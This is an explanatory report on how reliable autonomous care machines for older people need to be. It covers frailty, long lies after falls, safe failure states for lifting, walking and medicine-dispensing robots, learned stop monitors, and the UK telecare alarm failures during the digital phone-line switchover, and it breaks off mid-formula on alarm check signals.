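# Reliability of AI systems that make decisions in elder care: safe failure, data and the replacement of human carers

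## Care machines and the decisions they make

A care machine is a robot, sensor system, medicine dispenser or home assistant that performs or triggers part of an older person's care. Care machines range from a sensor on a front door to robots that move between rooms and devices that strap onto the legs to help them move. Some work in care homes with staff nearby and others in private homes where the older person is alone. A growing number act without anyone approving each step. How reliable a care machine needs to be depends on how badly a mistake could hurt the person and which decisions its makers let it make.

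Much of the interest in these machines comes from a shortage of carers. In the United States, the shortage of home care aides is getting worse because of low wages, high turnover and heavy workloads, according to ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026). The need for care is also growing. China had more than 323 million people aged 60 or over at the end of 2025, about 23% of its population, according to official data in Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026). The US population aged 65 or over is projected to reach 82 million by 2050, over 40% more than in 2022, and 46% of Americans aged 75 or over already report a disability, according to Stanford's *Researchers prepare robots for an aging society*. These figures count people who may need care, so they don't measure the shortage of carers itself.

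### Why the same mistake harms a frail person more

Frailty is a state of reduced physical reserve in which a small shock, such as a minor fall or a missed dose, can cause lasting harm. It is not the same as old age, since only a quarter to a half of people over 85 are frail, according to the review *Frailty in Older People* (2013). *Frailty syndrome in older adults* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of older people who are frail at 10–15% in the community and above 40% in hospitals and institutions.

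Doctors measure frailty in two main ways. In one, they check for unintended weight loss, exhaustion, low activity, slow walking and a weak grip. A person with three or more of these signs is frail, and a person with one or two is "pre-frail". In the study that established the signs, which followed 5,210 people aged 65 and over, 43% of the frail group had died after seven years, against 23% of the pre-frail and 12% of the rest. The other method, the frailty index, divides the number of health problems a person has by the number the doctor checked for, so 20 problems out of a possible 92 give an index of 0.22. At an index of around 0.67, the body seems unable to withstand any further problem. The index has the advantage of treating frailty as a matter of degree. A care machine's margin for error also shrinks gradually as its user becomes frailer, and differently for each user.

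Hanlon, Gompertz and colleagues (2026), in *Why should we assess the degree of frailty in primary care?*, describe two reasons why a shock such as an infection or a drug side effect harms frail people more. Frail people have less resistance, so the shock does more damage at the start, and their recovery is then slow or incomplete. In one study of 273 older hospital patients, half of the frail patients who developed delirium, a sudden state of confusion, had died within 88 days, compared with 359 days for those with delirium who were not frail. Delirium does not explain the whole gap, because frail patients would have died sooner even without it. If a care machine fails to prompt someone to drink, a fit user may become thirsty, while a frail one may become confused and unsteady.

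### The long lie

By convention, a long lie is more than an hour on the floor after a fall, but studies listed in the review *Concept of the term long lie* have used thresholds from 15 minutes to seven hours. The fall itself is often minor. People stay down mainly because they cannot get up, and rarely because of injury, according to *Therapy options for those affected by a long lie after a fall*. The harm comes afterwards, from dehydration, cold, pressure sores, pneumonia and muscle breakdown. Prolonged immobility was the cause in 65% of the 343 hospital patients with muscle breakdown in *Rhabdomyolysis in older adults*.

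About one in five older people who fall spend over an hour on the floor, according to the study protocol *Understanding The Scale, Impact, And Care Trajectory For Patients* (2026); other estimates are nearer one in eight. This is more common among the very old. *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor* (Fleming and Brayne, 2008) followed 110 people aged over 90, most of them in Cambridge, for a year. Sixty-six fell, 265 times in total, and they were alone in 82% of the falls. Fifty-three of the 66 needed help to get up at least once, and 20 lay on the floor for an hour or more. Thirteen of those 20 had severe cognitive impairment.

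The damage done by the hour itself is less certain than some often-repeated figures suggest. *Getting up With Lateral Thinking* repeats the claim that half of the people who lie on the floor for over an hour die within six months. The figure comes from *How dangerous are falls in old people at home?*, a 1981 survey by Wild, Nayak and Isaacs of 125 people who had fallen. Only 20 of them had been on the floor that long, so the figure would rest on about ten deaths. More recently, Walters and Baxter's *Older patients presenting with a fall and long lie* reviewed the notes of 370 patients over 80 at a Southampton hospital. It found no strong link between the length of the lie and the blood marker for muscle damage, and only 4% had a warning of kidney injury. But staff had not recorded a lie time for 60 patients or tested the marker in 128, so the study could easily have missed a real link. A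 serious injury can also be the reason someone stays down. Whether or not the lie causes the harm, long lies are associated with bad outcomes. In Fleming and Brayne's study, 12 of the 20 people who had a long lie had a fall-related hospital admission during the year.

Most of these people had a way to call for help. In Fleming and Brayne's study, 38 long lies happened to people with a call alarm, and in 37 of them the person did not use it. One woman had left her pendant out of reach on the bedside table and lay on the floor all night. Another was wearing hers but did not press it because she feared being taken to hospital. Fleming and Brayne suggested that automatic detectors, which work without a button press, could help people with cognitive impairment in particular. This is a good reason to let a machine decide when to call for help, at least for this task.

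### Five kinds of machine

This section sorts care machines by what a wrong decision can do to the person, which is more useful here than sorting them by how they work, as engineers tend to do. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) uses five categories: robots that help through social contact, robots that help people move, robots that a person steers remotely, service robots that carry and clean, and background sensors. It describes service robots as posing minimal safety risks, but these robots also carry medicine, and one that is too slow and light to injure anyone can still bring the wrong pills.

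Monitoring and alarm systems never touch anyone, but they can do harm by leaving a person without help. In Luyang District in the Chinese city of Hefei, a government programme that began in 2025 has put door sensors and smoke detectors into the homes of more than 600 people who live alone, most of them aged 80 or over. When a door has not moved for 24 hours, or a detector picks up smoke, the system alerts a community worker by phone. Relatives, community workers and officials then respond in three tiers. The system produces about a dozen alerts a day, or roughly one per household every seven weeks, but Xinhua did not report how many were emergencies. Because of the 24-hour rule, someone who falls just after coming home could be on the floor for a day before the door sensor triggers an alert. A community centre elsewhere in the city has introduced fall detectors that use millimetre-wave radar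 to detect the fall itself.

Machines that give reminders and hold conversations do harm through what the person then does or fails to do. Familiar examples are voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa and tabletop companions such as ElliQ. A newer one is Hello Robot's Stretch 4, a wheeled robot that a University of New Hampshire laboratory is piloting in the flat of Brenda and Brian Marquis in Durham, New Hampshire. Brian has dementia and a brain injury, and Brenda, who looks after him, uses a motorised wheelchair. Both are 59, younger than most of the people such robots are meant for, but their needs are similar. In spring 2026, the robot played a spoken question several times a day about whether Brian wanted to exercise, and showed a workout video once he said yes. It also prompts him to eat lunch and drink water. The pilot shows that the robot can do useful work in an ordinary flat, but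 one household is far too few to show how often it goes wrong.

Medication systems are riskier because a swallowed dose is hard to take back. An automatic dispenser holds doses that a pharmacist or relative has sorted, and releases each one at its set time. Service robots can also deliver medicines, but Stretch 4's role in Durham is to give reminders, so people still handle the pills. *Facilitating the Emergence of Assistive Robots to Support Frailty* (Higgins, Potter and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops held in 2022 with older people, carers and health professionals. One requirement from the workshops was that a robot should confirm that the person had taken the medicine as well as prompt for it. Confirming is much harder than reminding, and a machine that wrongly concludes that someone has missed a dose may prompt them to take a second.

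Robots that fetch and carry move around people who may be unsteady, and the workshop participants often mentioned the risk of tripping over one. Knutsson (2026), in *A wheeled robot may beat humanoids into your home*, presents Stretch 4 as a practical alternative to robots that walk and balance. Its wheels avoid one danger of humanoids, which can lose their balance and fall on the person beside them. Handling objects is the harder part, and the best results still come from laboratories. TidyBot, a one-armed prototype from researchers at Stanford, Columbia and Princeton, put away 85% of items correctly in tests. A misplaced sock hardly matters, but a misplaced walking frame could leave its owner unable to get to the toilet.

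Machines that lift or steady a person apply force to the body, so a mistake affects the person immediately. The Chinese company Anhui Sanlian makes a powered leg frame, or exoskeleton, now in its fourth generation and used mainly in elderly care facilities. The company says the device detects when a user needs help lifting a leg and eases off when the user stops. This timing is difficult to get right. Steve Collins, a mechanical engineer at Stanford, spent five years on an artificial foot that worked perfectly as a mechanism but made walking more tiring. His laboratory's later ankle exoskeleton let young adults walk 9% faster outdoors using 17% less energy, with similar gains for people in their 70s and 80s on a treadmill. Machines that lift people are further off. Allison Okamura's group at Stanford, working with researchers at MIT, has used inflatable tubes that curl under a person to raise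 them out of bed, but this is still research.

### What counts as an autonomous decision

An autonomous decision is a choice that a machine makes and acts on without a person approving it at the time. The term applies to individual choices rather than whole machines, because most care machines make some choices themselves and leave others to people.

A machine makes an autonomous decision when its own assessment of the situation determines what happens next. A dispenser that opens at eight every morning makes no decisions, because a person set the time and the drawer opens whether the owner is waiting beside it, has already taken her tablets or is lying on the floor. When a nurse drives a video-call robot down a corridor from another building, the nurse chooses each movement, so the robot's actions are not autonomous either. The Hefei door system does make autonomous decisions, though very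 crude ones: it reads the door, applies a rule and sends an alert. A person still decides how to respond. The exoskeleton has to make its decisions autonomously because the step would be over before anyone could approve the push.

The user's approval is a limited safeguard. Brian Marquis says yes before the exercise video starts, so the decision is his, and a poor one on a given day does him little harm. But if someone has forgotten taking a first dose, their agreement to a second does not protect them. Participants in workshops run by Higgins and colleagues wanted a robot's autonomy to vary with the user's condition, so that a kitchen robot, for example, would do more of the cooking when its owner is unwell. The request is reasonable, though the researchers add that too much help can increase frailty. It also means that the machine makes the most decisions on the days when the person is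 least able to notice a mistake.

Not raising an alarm is also a decision. *Privacy-Preserving Approach for Early Detection of Long-Lie Incidents* reports a pilot of a fall detector with healthy volunteers. After registering a fall, the detector waits 15 minutes and flags a long lie only if the body's orientation has changed by less than 15% in that time. This is meant to avoid alarms for people who are getting up by themselves, which is sensible, since many do. But some people keep moving and cannot get up. One care-home resident in Fleming and Brayne's study took over an hour to crawl round her bed to the call bell, and under this rule her crawling could have counted as recovery. Nobody receives a message when the detector does not raise an alarm, so from outside its decision looks the same as a broken sensor.

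### An example: a woman of 84

For example, a woman of 84 lives alone, takes five medicines and needs help to stand. A carer visits each morning and evening. Between visits, the woman has a fall detector on her bedroom wall, a voice assistant that reminds her to take her tablets and can make calls, and a mobile robot that brings her water and her walking frame.

At eight in the evening, after the carer has left, a timer triggers the assistant's reminder for an older woman to take her tablets. She answers that she has already taken them, and the assistant must decide whether to accept her answer, repeat the reminder or message the carer. If it repeats the reminder and she takes a second dose, she may be more likely to fall. Falls usually have several interacting causes, including drugs and frailty, according to *Frailty, Inflammaging, and Polypharmacy as Interacting Determinants of Falls in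 Older Women*. Later, a robot brings her walking frame and must choose where to leave it so that she can reach it and the path to the bathroom stays clear.

Suppose a woman slides off the edge of her bed at eleven at night. She is uninjured but cannot stand, and she spends the next half hour trying to pull herself up by the mattress. Her fall detector registers a fall and then a lot of movement. If it classifies the movement as recovery and withholds the alarm, nobody will know she is on the floor until the carer arrives in the morning.

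## What it means for a care machine to fail safely

In the last example, the fall detector worked as its makers intended, but the woman was still left on the floor, as she would have been if the battery had been flat. Whether a failure is safe depends on the person's situation afterwards, because a machine can be still, undamaged and harmless to touch while its user is in danger.

### Safe states

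*Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (ISO, 2014) defines a safe state as a condition in which a robot "does not present an impending hazard". This definition suits a robot whose main danger is hitting someone. It works less well for a robot that people depend on, because a robot that shuts down in front of the bathroom door meets the definition even though it blocks the person's way. For care, a better definition is the condition a machine should reach after a fault, in which the risk to the person is acceptable. ISO defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, and how much risk is acceptable depends on how frail the user is.

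A fail-safe machine reaches a safe state by stopping or shutting down. For example, a wheeled robot with a broken sensor can stay where it is. A fail-operational machine continues its essential function after a fault because stopping would cause harm. It therefore needs spares, such as a second motor or battery. Many machines can also lose function gradually. A home robot with a failing battery might stop carrying drinks first and keep its last charge for calling help. Fail-safe designs are usually cheaper and easier to trust, because their safe state doesn't depend on power or working software.

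Safety is also different from reliability, which is how consistently a machine does its job. In *Does A Loss Of Social Credibility Impact Robot Safety?*, Menon and Holthaus remark that a system that does nothing is "perfectly safe", but this is true only if nobody relies on it. They studied Care-O-bot, a mobile robot, and separate its physical hazards, such as crushing someone, from its functional hazards, such as failing to remind someone to take medicine or reminding them too often. Switching the robot off removes most of the physical hazards but leaves the person without reminders. For a machine with a protective job, then, poor reliability is a safety problem. A reliable machine can also be unsafe. For example, a dispenser that opens punctually every evening could cause a double dose if a visiting daughter has already given the tablets.

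The functional hazards are hard to list in advance because users and carers can set up their own routines on Care-O-bot. Someone inexperienced might programme reminders at the wrong interval, or a routine that keeps the robot in another room, where it cannot see the person it is supposed to watch. Menon and Holthaus worked from the robot's design and earlier research, so they identified possible failures but not how often they occur.

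### A lift that loses power

Suppose the power fails while a robot is lifting a man out of bed. If its arms went limp, it would drop him, so cutting the power, the normal safe response in machinery, would be dangerous. It is much safer for the arms to freeze in place. Engineers can achieve this with a self-locking brake, which a spring holds shut unless current flows to open it. When the current stops, the brake closes without relying on software.

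Freezing is only a temporary measure, however, because a frail man cannot hang above his bed for an hour without harm. The machine also needs a way to bring him down. If a carer is present, a hand-operated release that lowers him slowly is enough. If he is alone, the robot has to finish the lowering itself on reserve power, and it should not begin a lift unless the reserve holds enough charge to complete it. It should also call for help automatically, since he may not be able to reach a phone or a pendant. The brake is therefore fail-safe, and the lowering is fail-operational.

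A report on standards for humanoid robots from the engineering association IEEE (2025) outlines a scale for how a robot behaves when it loses power. At the lowest level, power to every part cuts out. At the next, brakes absorb the energy of the robot's movement. Above that, the robot curls up to make itself smaller. At the fourth level, it looks at its surroundings and moves to a safe position, ideally with enough reserve power to do this after the main supply fails. At the highest level, the robot always holds itself so that a collapse would miss anyone nearby. This order is reasonable for a robot walking through a warehouse, but not for one lifting a person. A robot that curled up with someone in its arms could crush them, and no posture allows it to collapse away from a person it is holding. For lifting, brakes and reserve power matter most, along with a wide base that does not tip over.

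### A walking robot and its emergency stop

The base matters because brakes do not make a two-legged robot safe. A humanoid stays upright by constantly adjusting its balance, and IEEE warns that one may topple even with every joint locked and the power off. An emergency stop brings an ordinary machine to rest by cutting its power, but a humanoid stopped this way in mid-stride falls, possibly onto the person who stopped it. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

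Ding and colleagues at Siemens tried to pinpoint the difficulty. They put a Unitree G1 humanoid in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres, with a light curtain across the open side. When someone breaks the beam or presses the stop button, a safety-rated controller sends a wireless command, and the robot's own software brings it to a balanced standstill. Standard methods can assess every link in this chain up to the radio message. In a comparable Siemens emergency stop for ordinary machinery, the last link is a pair of switches that cut the power, and the whole chain has a rate of 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours. The humanoid relies on its balance software instead of these switches, so it can stop safely only if that software keeps working, and nobody has established a failure rate for it.

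The Siemens team cut the robot's connection in four different ways, three times each, and reported that it reached a stable standstill all 12 times, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but 12 trials are few, because a robot that fell over in one stop out of five would still have about a 7% chance of passing all 12. The team left the reliability of stops during walking and handling objects to a follow-up study.

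A balanced stop is difficult. A robot with one foot in the air has to put it down first, so stopping takes longer at some moments than at others, and stopping too sharply can tip the robot over. The Siemens team put the worst-case time from detection to standstill at about 1.1 seconds. Safety engineers assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, so someone walking towards the robot would cover nearly 1.8 metres before it stopped, not counting the robot's own movement. IEEE gives the example of a safe zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height. Either distance would be manageable in a factory, but a robot that hands an older person her walking frame has to be within arm's reach.

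Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation for the standards body ASTM, lists stability as the first safety concern for humanoid robots. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* quotes Melonee Wise, speaking as chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, saying that the industry lacked even the basic red button for stopping a robot. The draft of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers self-balancing robots in industry but not in homes.

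A robot that can no longer stop on its feet can still fall more gently. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026), the robot attempts a stop only when two separate estimates both indicate that it will succeed, and otherwise uses its joints to slow its fall. IEEE also suggests soft surfaces, a low centre of gravity and airbags. These measures reduce the harm, but a slowed fall onto a frail person could still break bones. Unless a task needs legs, a wheeled robot with a heavy base is the safer choice for a private home, because it can stop by switching off.

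### A robot that stops in a doorway

Even a wheeled robot can stop in the wrong place. Suppose its navigation fails in a bedroom doorway while its owner is in the bedroom, and it stops there, as its designers intended. It will not fall, and it meets ISO's definition of a safe state. But its owner cannot get to the toilet, and if she falls while trying to climb past the robot, it also blocks the carer's way in.

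In workshops run by Higgins and colleagues, older people accepted that any technology would sometimes fail, and four of them stressed that a robot should "fail safely". Their example was EasyUp, an imaginary robot that offers a steadying arm on the stairs and could call for help if it broke down. Participants also wanted robots to be easy to see and able to move to a safe place. Higgins and colleagues therefore made it a design requirement that failures should neither injure users nor strand them. If EasyUp's arm stopped working halfway up the stairs, its user might not be hurt but would be stranded on a step, with no support for going up or down.

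A robot that fails in a doorway should use what still works to get out of the way, for instance by backing up slowly along the path it has just taken. If it cannot move at all, someone has to be able to push it aside. A strong carer can push quite a heavy robot, but a person who needs help to stand cannot, so the robot needs to be light or have wheels that release easily. A machine that lifts people, however, needs brakes that stay locked when the power fails. A robot that both lifts people and moves around the house therefore needs arm brakes that hold and wheel brakes that a frail person can release, though never during a lift. The robot can also avoid blocking people, for example by waiting for them to pass before it enters a narrow space and by staying out of doorways when its battery is low.

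Restarting is another difficulty. In the Siemens work area, the robot stays still after a stop until a person has cleared the area and confirmed that it may move. This is normal practice in factories and prevents a machine from starting while someone's hand is inside it. In a factory, an operator is usually a few steps away. In a home at night, the only person there may be unable to get past the robot and confused about what she has to do. The design needs a reset that she can manage, or a call to someone who can come.

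### An uncertain dose

A medicine dispenser may have no safe state to fall back on, since doing nothing can also cause harm. Suppose the drawer has opened and the tablets are gone, but the sensor cannot show whether the patient swallowed them, dropped them or put them in a pocket. The dispenser can release another dose or hold it back. For a blood thinner, holding back is probably safer, since a double dose can cause bleeding. But a person with Parkinson's disease who misses a dose may become too stiff to move, and may then fall.

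The right response to an uncertain dose depends on the medicine, so a pharmacist or doctor needs to decide it in advance. For each medicine, they can specify whether a possible double dose or a possible missed dose is worse, and how long the machine can wait. The dispenser should then keep the next dose locked, ask the person whether she took the last one, and pass the question to a carer or pharmacist if she is forgetful or her answer does not settle it. In every case it should record the dose as uncertain, because marking it "taken" would mislead everyone who reads the record later. The main safeguard is a person who can go and look, since the dose remains uncertain if nobody answers the phone.

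Stopping is also unsafe, though less obviously, when a robot gives reminders. A Care-O-bot reminder reduces a risk only if the person acts on it, and Menon and Holthaus argue that people who find a robot irritating may ignore it or turn it off. They propose, without having tested it, that the robot postpone less important interruptions, such as offering a drink, so that people still respond to urgent ones. For a frail person, even the offer of a drink may be important, so someone has to choose carefully what the robot can postpone.

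### A separate monitor

Many newer robots use a learned controller, which is software that learned its behaviour from examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Nobody can rule out a dangerous movement by inspecting such a controller line by line. A common solution is to let the learned controller perform the task and add a much simpler monitor that can override it.

The learned controller chooses a movement while the monitor, running on its own hardware, checks measurements such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, the robot's speed or the force on an arm against fixed limits. If a measurement breaks a limit, the monitor either cuts the power or switches to a simple fallback movement, and the robot then stays stopped until someone resets it. The monitor also stops the robot if regular messages no longer arrive, whatever the cause.

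The monitor needs to be simple so that engineers can test all of it, and separate from the controller so that one fault cannot disable both. If they share a camera, a smear on the lens blinds both. For the same reason, Ding and colleagues left their robot's own obstacle detector out of the safety case, since they had not shown that it was independent.

Care-O-bot has such a monitor. Three laser sensors at ankle height scan all the way round its base, and a safety controller can cut the torque to its joints when they detect an obstacle. Emergency buttons and a wireless stop can also cut it. But the arm joint has no sensors, so the monitor can't prevent the arm from crushing a hand, and Menon and Holthaus conclude that a person has to watch constantly whenever the robot uses its arms near people. They also warn that after a fault an arm could stick in an unpredictable position and spill a hot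 drink. Cutting the torque would not help with that and might make it worse.

Monitoring is harder for a robot on legs, because the monitor has to estimate whether the robot could stop safely from its current position. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to predict this, so that it could trigger a stop while stopping was still safe. To get training data, they recorded a Unitree G1 picking up an object, carrying it and putting it down, then simulated an emergency stop from many moments in the recordings and noted whether the robot fell or hit something. The dangerous moments came mostly during picking up and putting down, when the arms were close to other objects. In care, the robot is also likely to be closest to the person at those moments.

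On new recordings from the real robot, the monitor caught 94.1% of the moments when a stop would have failed, but it also wrongly flagged 30% of the moments when a stop would have worked. If every flag triggered a stop, this robot would rarely finish a job. In simulation, Sun and colleagues could adjust the balance. The most cautious setting caught 99.4% of unsafe moments and wrongly flagged 38% of safe ones, while the least cautious caught 81.5% and wrongly flagged about 1%. Too many false stops are also risky, because people may turn the robot off.

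On a floor with more friction, the share of unsafe moments that the monitor caught in simulation fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the robot tripped in ways that were missing from the training data. A robot at home may go from kitchen tiles to carpet several times a day, so this drop is a reason not to treat a learned monitor as equivalent to a simple one. Sun and colleagues suggest that catching over 99% of unsafe states satisfies an established industrial safety level, but that figure comes from simulation at the most cautious setting. Ding and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, later wrote that a monitor like this does not by itself support a certifiable failure rate.

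Even a perfect monitor of movement would miss many of the mistakes that matter in care. A robot can deliver the wrong tablets without exceeding any limit on speed, distance or force. In the case of the woman who fell, a monitor that checks for regular messages from the fall detector would have caught a flat battery, but it would have missed that the detector had misclassified her struggling as recovery. Catching that kind of mistake takes a second source of evidence about the person, such as a voice check or a bed sensor.

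### Planning for the moment of failure

Some faults arrive too quickly for any monitor, as when a gripper simply lets go. Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, start from the assumption that such failures will happen and ask how a robot can arrange its movements so that they do less harm. Their method scores each possible path:

total cost = motion cost + *w* × the sum of (*P* × *S*)

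The motion cost covers the effort of moving. *P* is the probability that, if a failure happened at a given moment, part of the robot or its load would harm a particular person or object. *S* is the severity of that harm. The robot adds up *P* × *S* for every moment on the path and everything it could harm, and the weight *w* sets how much this total counts against a shorter route. The calculation scores the robot's body, the object it carries and the object's contents separately, so a bottle and the hot water inside it can have different scores.

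Suppose a robot carries hot water past a man in an armchair and chooses the route with the lower total penalty. The motion penalty is 4 for the direct route and 5 for a wider one. Each route has two moments when a drop could scald him. The probability that a drop would do so is 0.3 at each moment on the direct route and 0.05 on the wider one. Scalding has a severity of 10. If expected harm has a weight of 1, the direct route totals 4 + (2 × 0.3 × 10) = 10 and the wider one 5 + (2 × 0.05 × 10) = 6, so the robot takes the wider route. With a weight of 0.1, the totals are 4.6 and 5.1, and it takes the direct route. The choice changes at a weight of 0.2. Scoring the scald as 1 instead of 10 has the same effect as cutting the weight to a tenth, so one wrong entry in a table of severities could make the robot take the direct route.

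Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot carrying hot water near a person, but they did not test that situation. Although FailBench, the simulator they built, can inject faults such as a dead joint, a weak grip, a noisy sensor or a loss of power, they tested the method on only one kind of fault, a dropped object. A simulated arm moved an object across a table along four paths, with other objects below. The researchers gave some of the objects below a severity of 10 and the rest 2. They ran each path 60 times with a 25% chance of a drop each time, so there were probably about 15 drops per path.

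| Path | Motion cost | Predicted harm | Total cost | Harm observed in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

Nguyen and colleagues say that the results generally match the predictions. That is true of paths 3 and 4, but the observed harm was almost ten times the prediction on path 1 and 13 times on path 2. The method did rank the safest and the most harmful paths correctly. But path 2, the most harmful, also has the lowest total cost, so a robot using these settings would choose it. Path 3 costs less than 1% more and did a fourteenth of the harm. With so few drops, chance may explain part of the gap, though probably not all of it.

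A likely cause is how the method estimates *P*. It uses the overlap, seen from above, between the outline of the load and the outline of whatever is underneath, as if things always fell straight down and stayed where they landed. By this measure, a bottle just to one side of the man's lap could have no chance of harming him, even though hot water splashes. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the geometry is too simple and suggest learning the probabilities from simulated failures.

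Even with better probabilities, the designer would still have to set the severities by hand, as in these tests. For care, the score would have to reflect how frail the person in the chair is. The method also ignores how likely the fault is to happen. That makes little difference when a robot compares two similar routes, but it matters if one route crosses a thick rug that might jolt the bottle loose. It also means that the score cannot be used to judge whether the robot should carry hot water at all, because a robot that drops one bottle in ten gets the same score as one that drops one in a million.

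## When power, networks or suppliers fail

A care machine that makes every decision well can still leave its user without help if its power, network or supplier fails. The fall detector, voice assistant and robot in the 84-year-old woman's home all need electricity. Most such devices also need a broadband or mobile connection, and many need their maker's servers. These failures often affect thousands of homes at once, so they can also overwhelm the carers who would normally step in. The best-documented case involves the alarm pendant, one of the simplest care machines.

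### Telecare alarms and the UK's digital phone lines

Telecare in the UK usually means a pendant or button that calls a monitoring centre, where an operator speaks to the person and sends help. About 2 million people use it, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Telecare National Action Plan* (2025). In 2017 BT announced that it would retire the analogue phone network, which most of the devices relied on. Keeping the old network would also have been unsafe, because manufacturers no longer make parts for it and reported faults rose by 45% in 2024, according to the UK government's *Moving landlines to digital technologies*.

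Moving phone lines from analogue to digital stopped some alarms from working. An older alarm sends its message to the centre as a series of tones. A digital line cuts sound into packets of data, and losing a packet can garble the tones even when a listener would hardly notice the loss. The Department of Health and Social Care confirms that analogue alarms fail more often on digital lines, though it gives no rate. Other alarms failed because of how they were connected after the move. In some cases the phone company had not identified the customer as an alarm user. The UK has more than 600 phone and broadband companies, and they controlled when each line moved, but local councils held the names of many alarm users.

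Two Virgin Media customers died in 2023 after their telecare alarms had stopped working. Comms Business' *Details emerge on incidents that halted digital switchover* reports that one died in June, six to eight days after the device failed, and the other in November, four to six days after. It reported no formal link between either death and the failed alarms. The consumer group Which? goes further, writing that the two people "died when their telecare devices failed". The published facts don't show whether a working alarm would have saved either of them.

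The deaths halted the programme. On 18 December 2023, BT and other firms agreed to stop forcing customers onto digital lines, as LBC's *Telecoms firms agree digital landline migration pause amid safety alarm concerns* (2023) reported. They also signed a charter with the UK government under which no alarm user would move until the phone company, the customer or the alarm company had confirmed that a working alarm was in place. The firms also promised to check for overlooked alarms among customers they had already moved without consent.

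### What Ofcom found

Ofcom (2025), the UK's telecoms regulator, fined Virgin Media £23.8 million for its conduct between August 2022 and December 2023, when it was moving customers to digital landlines. The company had not properly recorded which customers had telecare alarms, so people who needed help with the move did not get it. It also disconnected customers it knew had alarms if they did not respond to its messages, and their alarms could not reach the monitoring centre while the line was off. The fine would have been £34 million without a 30% discount for admitting liability and settling.

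Disconnecting people who don't reply is especially dangerous in elder care, because someone with dementia may not open any letters. Virgin Media now keeps trying to reach these customers instead of cutting them off. A later UK government protocol requires companies to try at least three times, through at least two channels, before ending a service. This is an improvement, but if a frail person doesn't answer three messages, that is a reason to send someone to visit.

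According to the BBC's *Virgin Media fined £24m for leaving vulnerable customers 'at risk of harm'*, Ofcom wrote that the disconnections put thousands of people at direct risk, but neither it nor Virgin Media said exactly how many or for how long. Virgin Media later contacted 42,991 alarm users to support their move, but this is not the number who lost their service. Ofcom's *Investigation into Virgin Media’s compliance with rules relating to vulnerable consumers* (2023) made no finding on whether the company had kept emergency calls available, because Ofcom chose to concentrate on alarm users.

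Similar weaknesses appeared at BT more than two years after the first death. In February 2026, Ofcom raised concerns about BT's calling campaign to customers who had not yet moved, according to Jackson (2026) in *Ofcom secure BT changes to protect vulnerable UK users*. Staff could wrongly record whether a customer had an alarm, and a customer whose alarm failed after the move might wait too long for BT to restore the line. BT added system alerts, more training and stronger checks after each move. Ofcom closed the case in September, with the last changes due by the end of November.

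### Where the switch stands

Forced moves resumed on a small scale after a further agreement in November 2024, which the UK government described in *Vulnerable people using safety alarms to be better protected*. Openreach, the BT company that runs most of the UK's phone lines, then tested a service in which its engineers moved the customer's line and alarm. Openreach (2025) reported that its engineers had successfully moved more than a thousand alarm users in the pilot, and the company extended the service across the UK in October 2025.

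By 30 November 2026, phone companies had moved more than 96% of 35.2 million landlines off the analogue network, leaving up to 1.4 million (Jackson, 2026, *Telecoms Minister urges UK providers to complete analogue phone switch-off safely*). Openreach's deadline is 31 January 2027, and Virgin Media and the regional company KCOM will follow later that year. In a letter to the companies, the telecoms minister, Ian Murray, acknowledged that the remaining customers may include some of the most vulnerable.

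Openreach will give homes that miss the January 2027 deadline a temporary emergency phone line, and will keep broadband running on it where it can (Jackson, 2026, *Openreach confirm post-January 2027 measures for UK analogue phone switch-off*). Business lines won't get this protection, and about 300,000 of them had still not moved with less than 100 days to go (Telecompaper, *Openreach warns one million copper lines still need to migrate to fibre*). This could affect older people too, because many housing providers still run analogue alarm systems for their residents (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026, *Telecare and the digital switchover*). If a housing scheme's alarms share a forgotten business line, disconnecting it could cut off the alarms for the whole building.

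Some newer alarms use the mobile network, and any that depend on 2G will need replacing again. UK operators finished switching off 3G in early 2026 and will switch off 2G by the end of 2033 at the latest. Alarm suppliers have also been slow to adapt. Which?'s *Major telecare providers putting vulnerable customers at risk during digital landline switchover* found that three of the seven large alarm companies whose websites it checked were still selling some devices that work only on analogue lines.

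### Power cuts and batteries

An analogue line carries power from the telephone exchange, so a simple corded phone keeps working in a power cut. A digital line depends on a router, which needs its own power supply. Ofcom's minimum is one hour of access to emergency services during a power cut, and the charter's signatories promised to work towards longer-lasting batteries.

The European standard for social alarms, EN 50134, calls for the unit in the home to have a reserve battery that lasts about a day, and to report a power failure or low battery to the monitoring centre. But the alarm's battery does not power the router. If the power fails at six in the evening and the router's battery lasts an hour, the alarm loses contact at seven, many hours before its own battery runs low, so its low-battery warning would never reach the centre. The alarm therefore has to report the power cut before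 the router shuts down, and the centre has to treat that report as a sign that it may soon lose contact.

A mobile connection avoids the router, but then the alarm depends on the nearest mast having power. An alarm with both broadband and mobile connections is safer, provided that a single fault, such as a power cut, can't stop both the router and the mast.

### Silent failure and check signals

A silent failure is a fault that stops protection without anyone finding out. A dead alarm cannot report its own fault, and its silence looks normal because for most of the year nobody falls. The remedy is for the device to send a short check signal at fixed intervals, and for the centre to raise a warning when the signals stop.

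Suppose a device reports every *T* minutes and the centre raises a warning after *k* missed reports in a row. The time for which protection can be lost unnoticed is:

between (*k* − 1) × *T* and *k* × *T*

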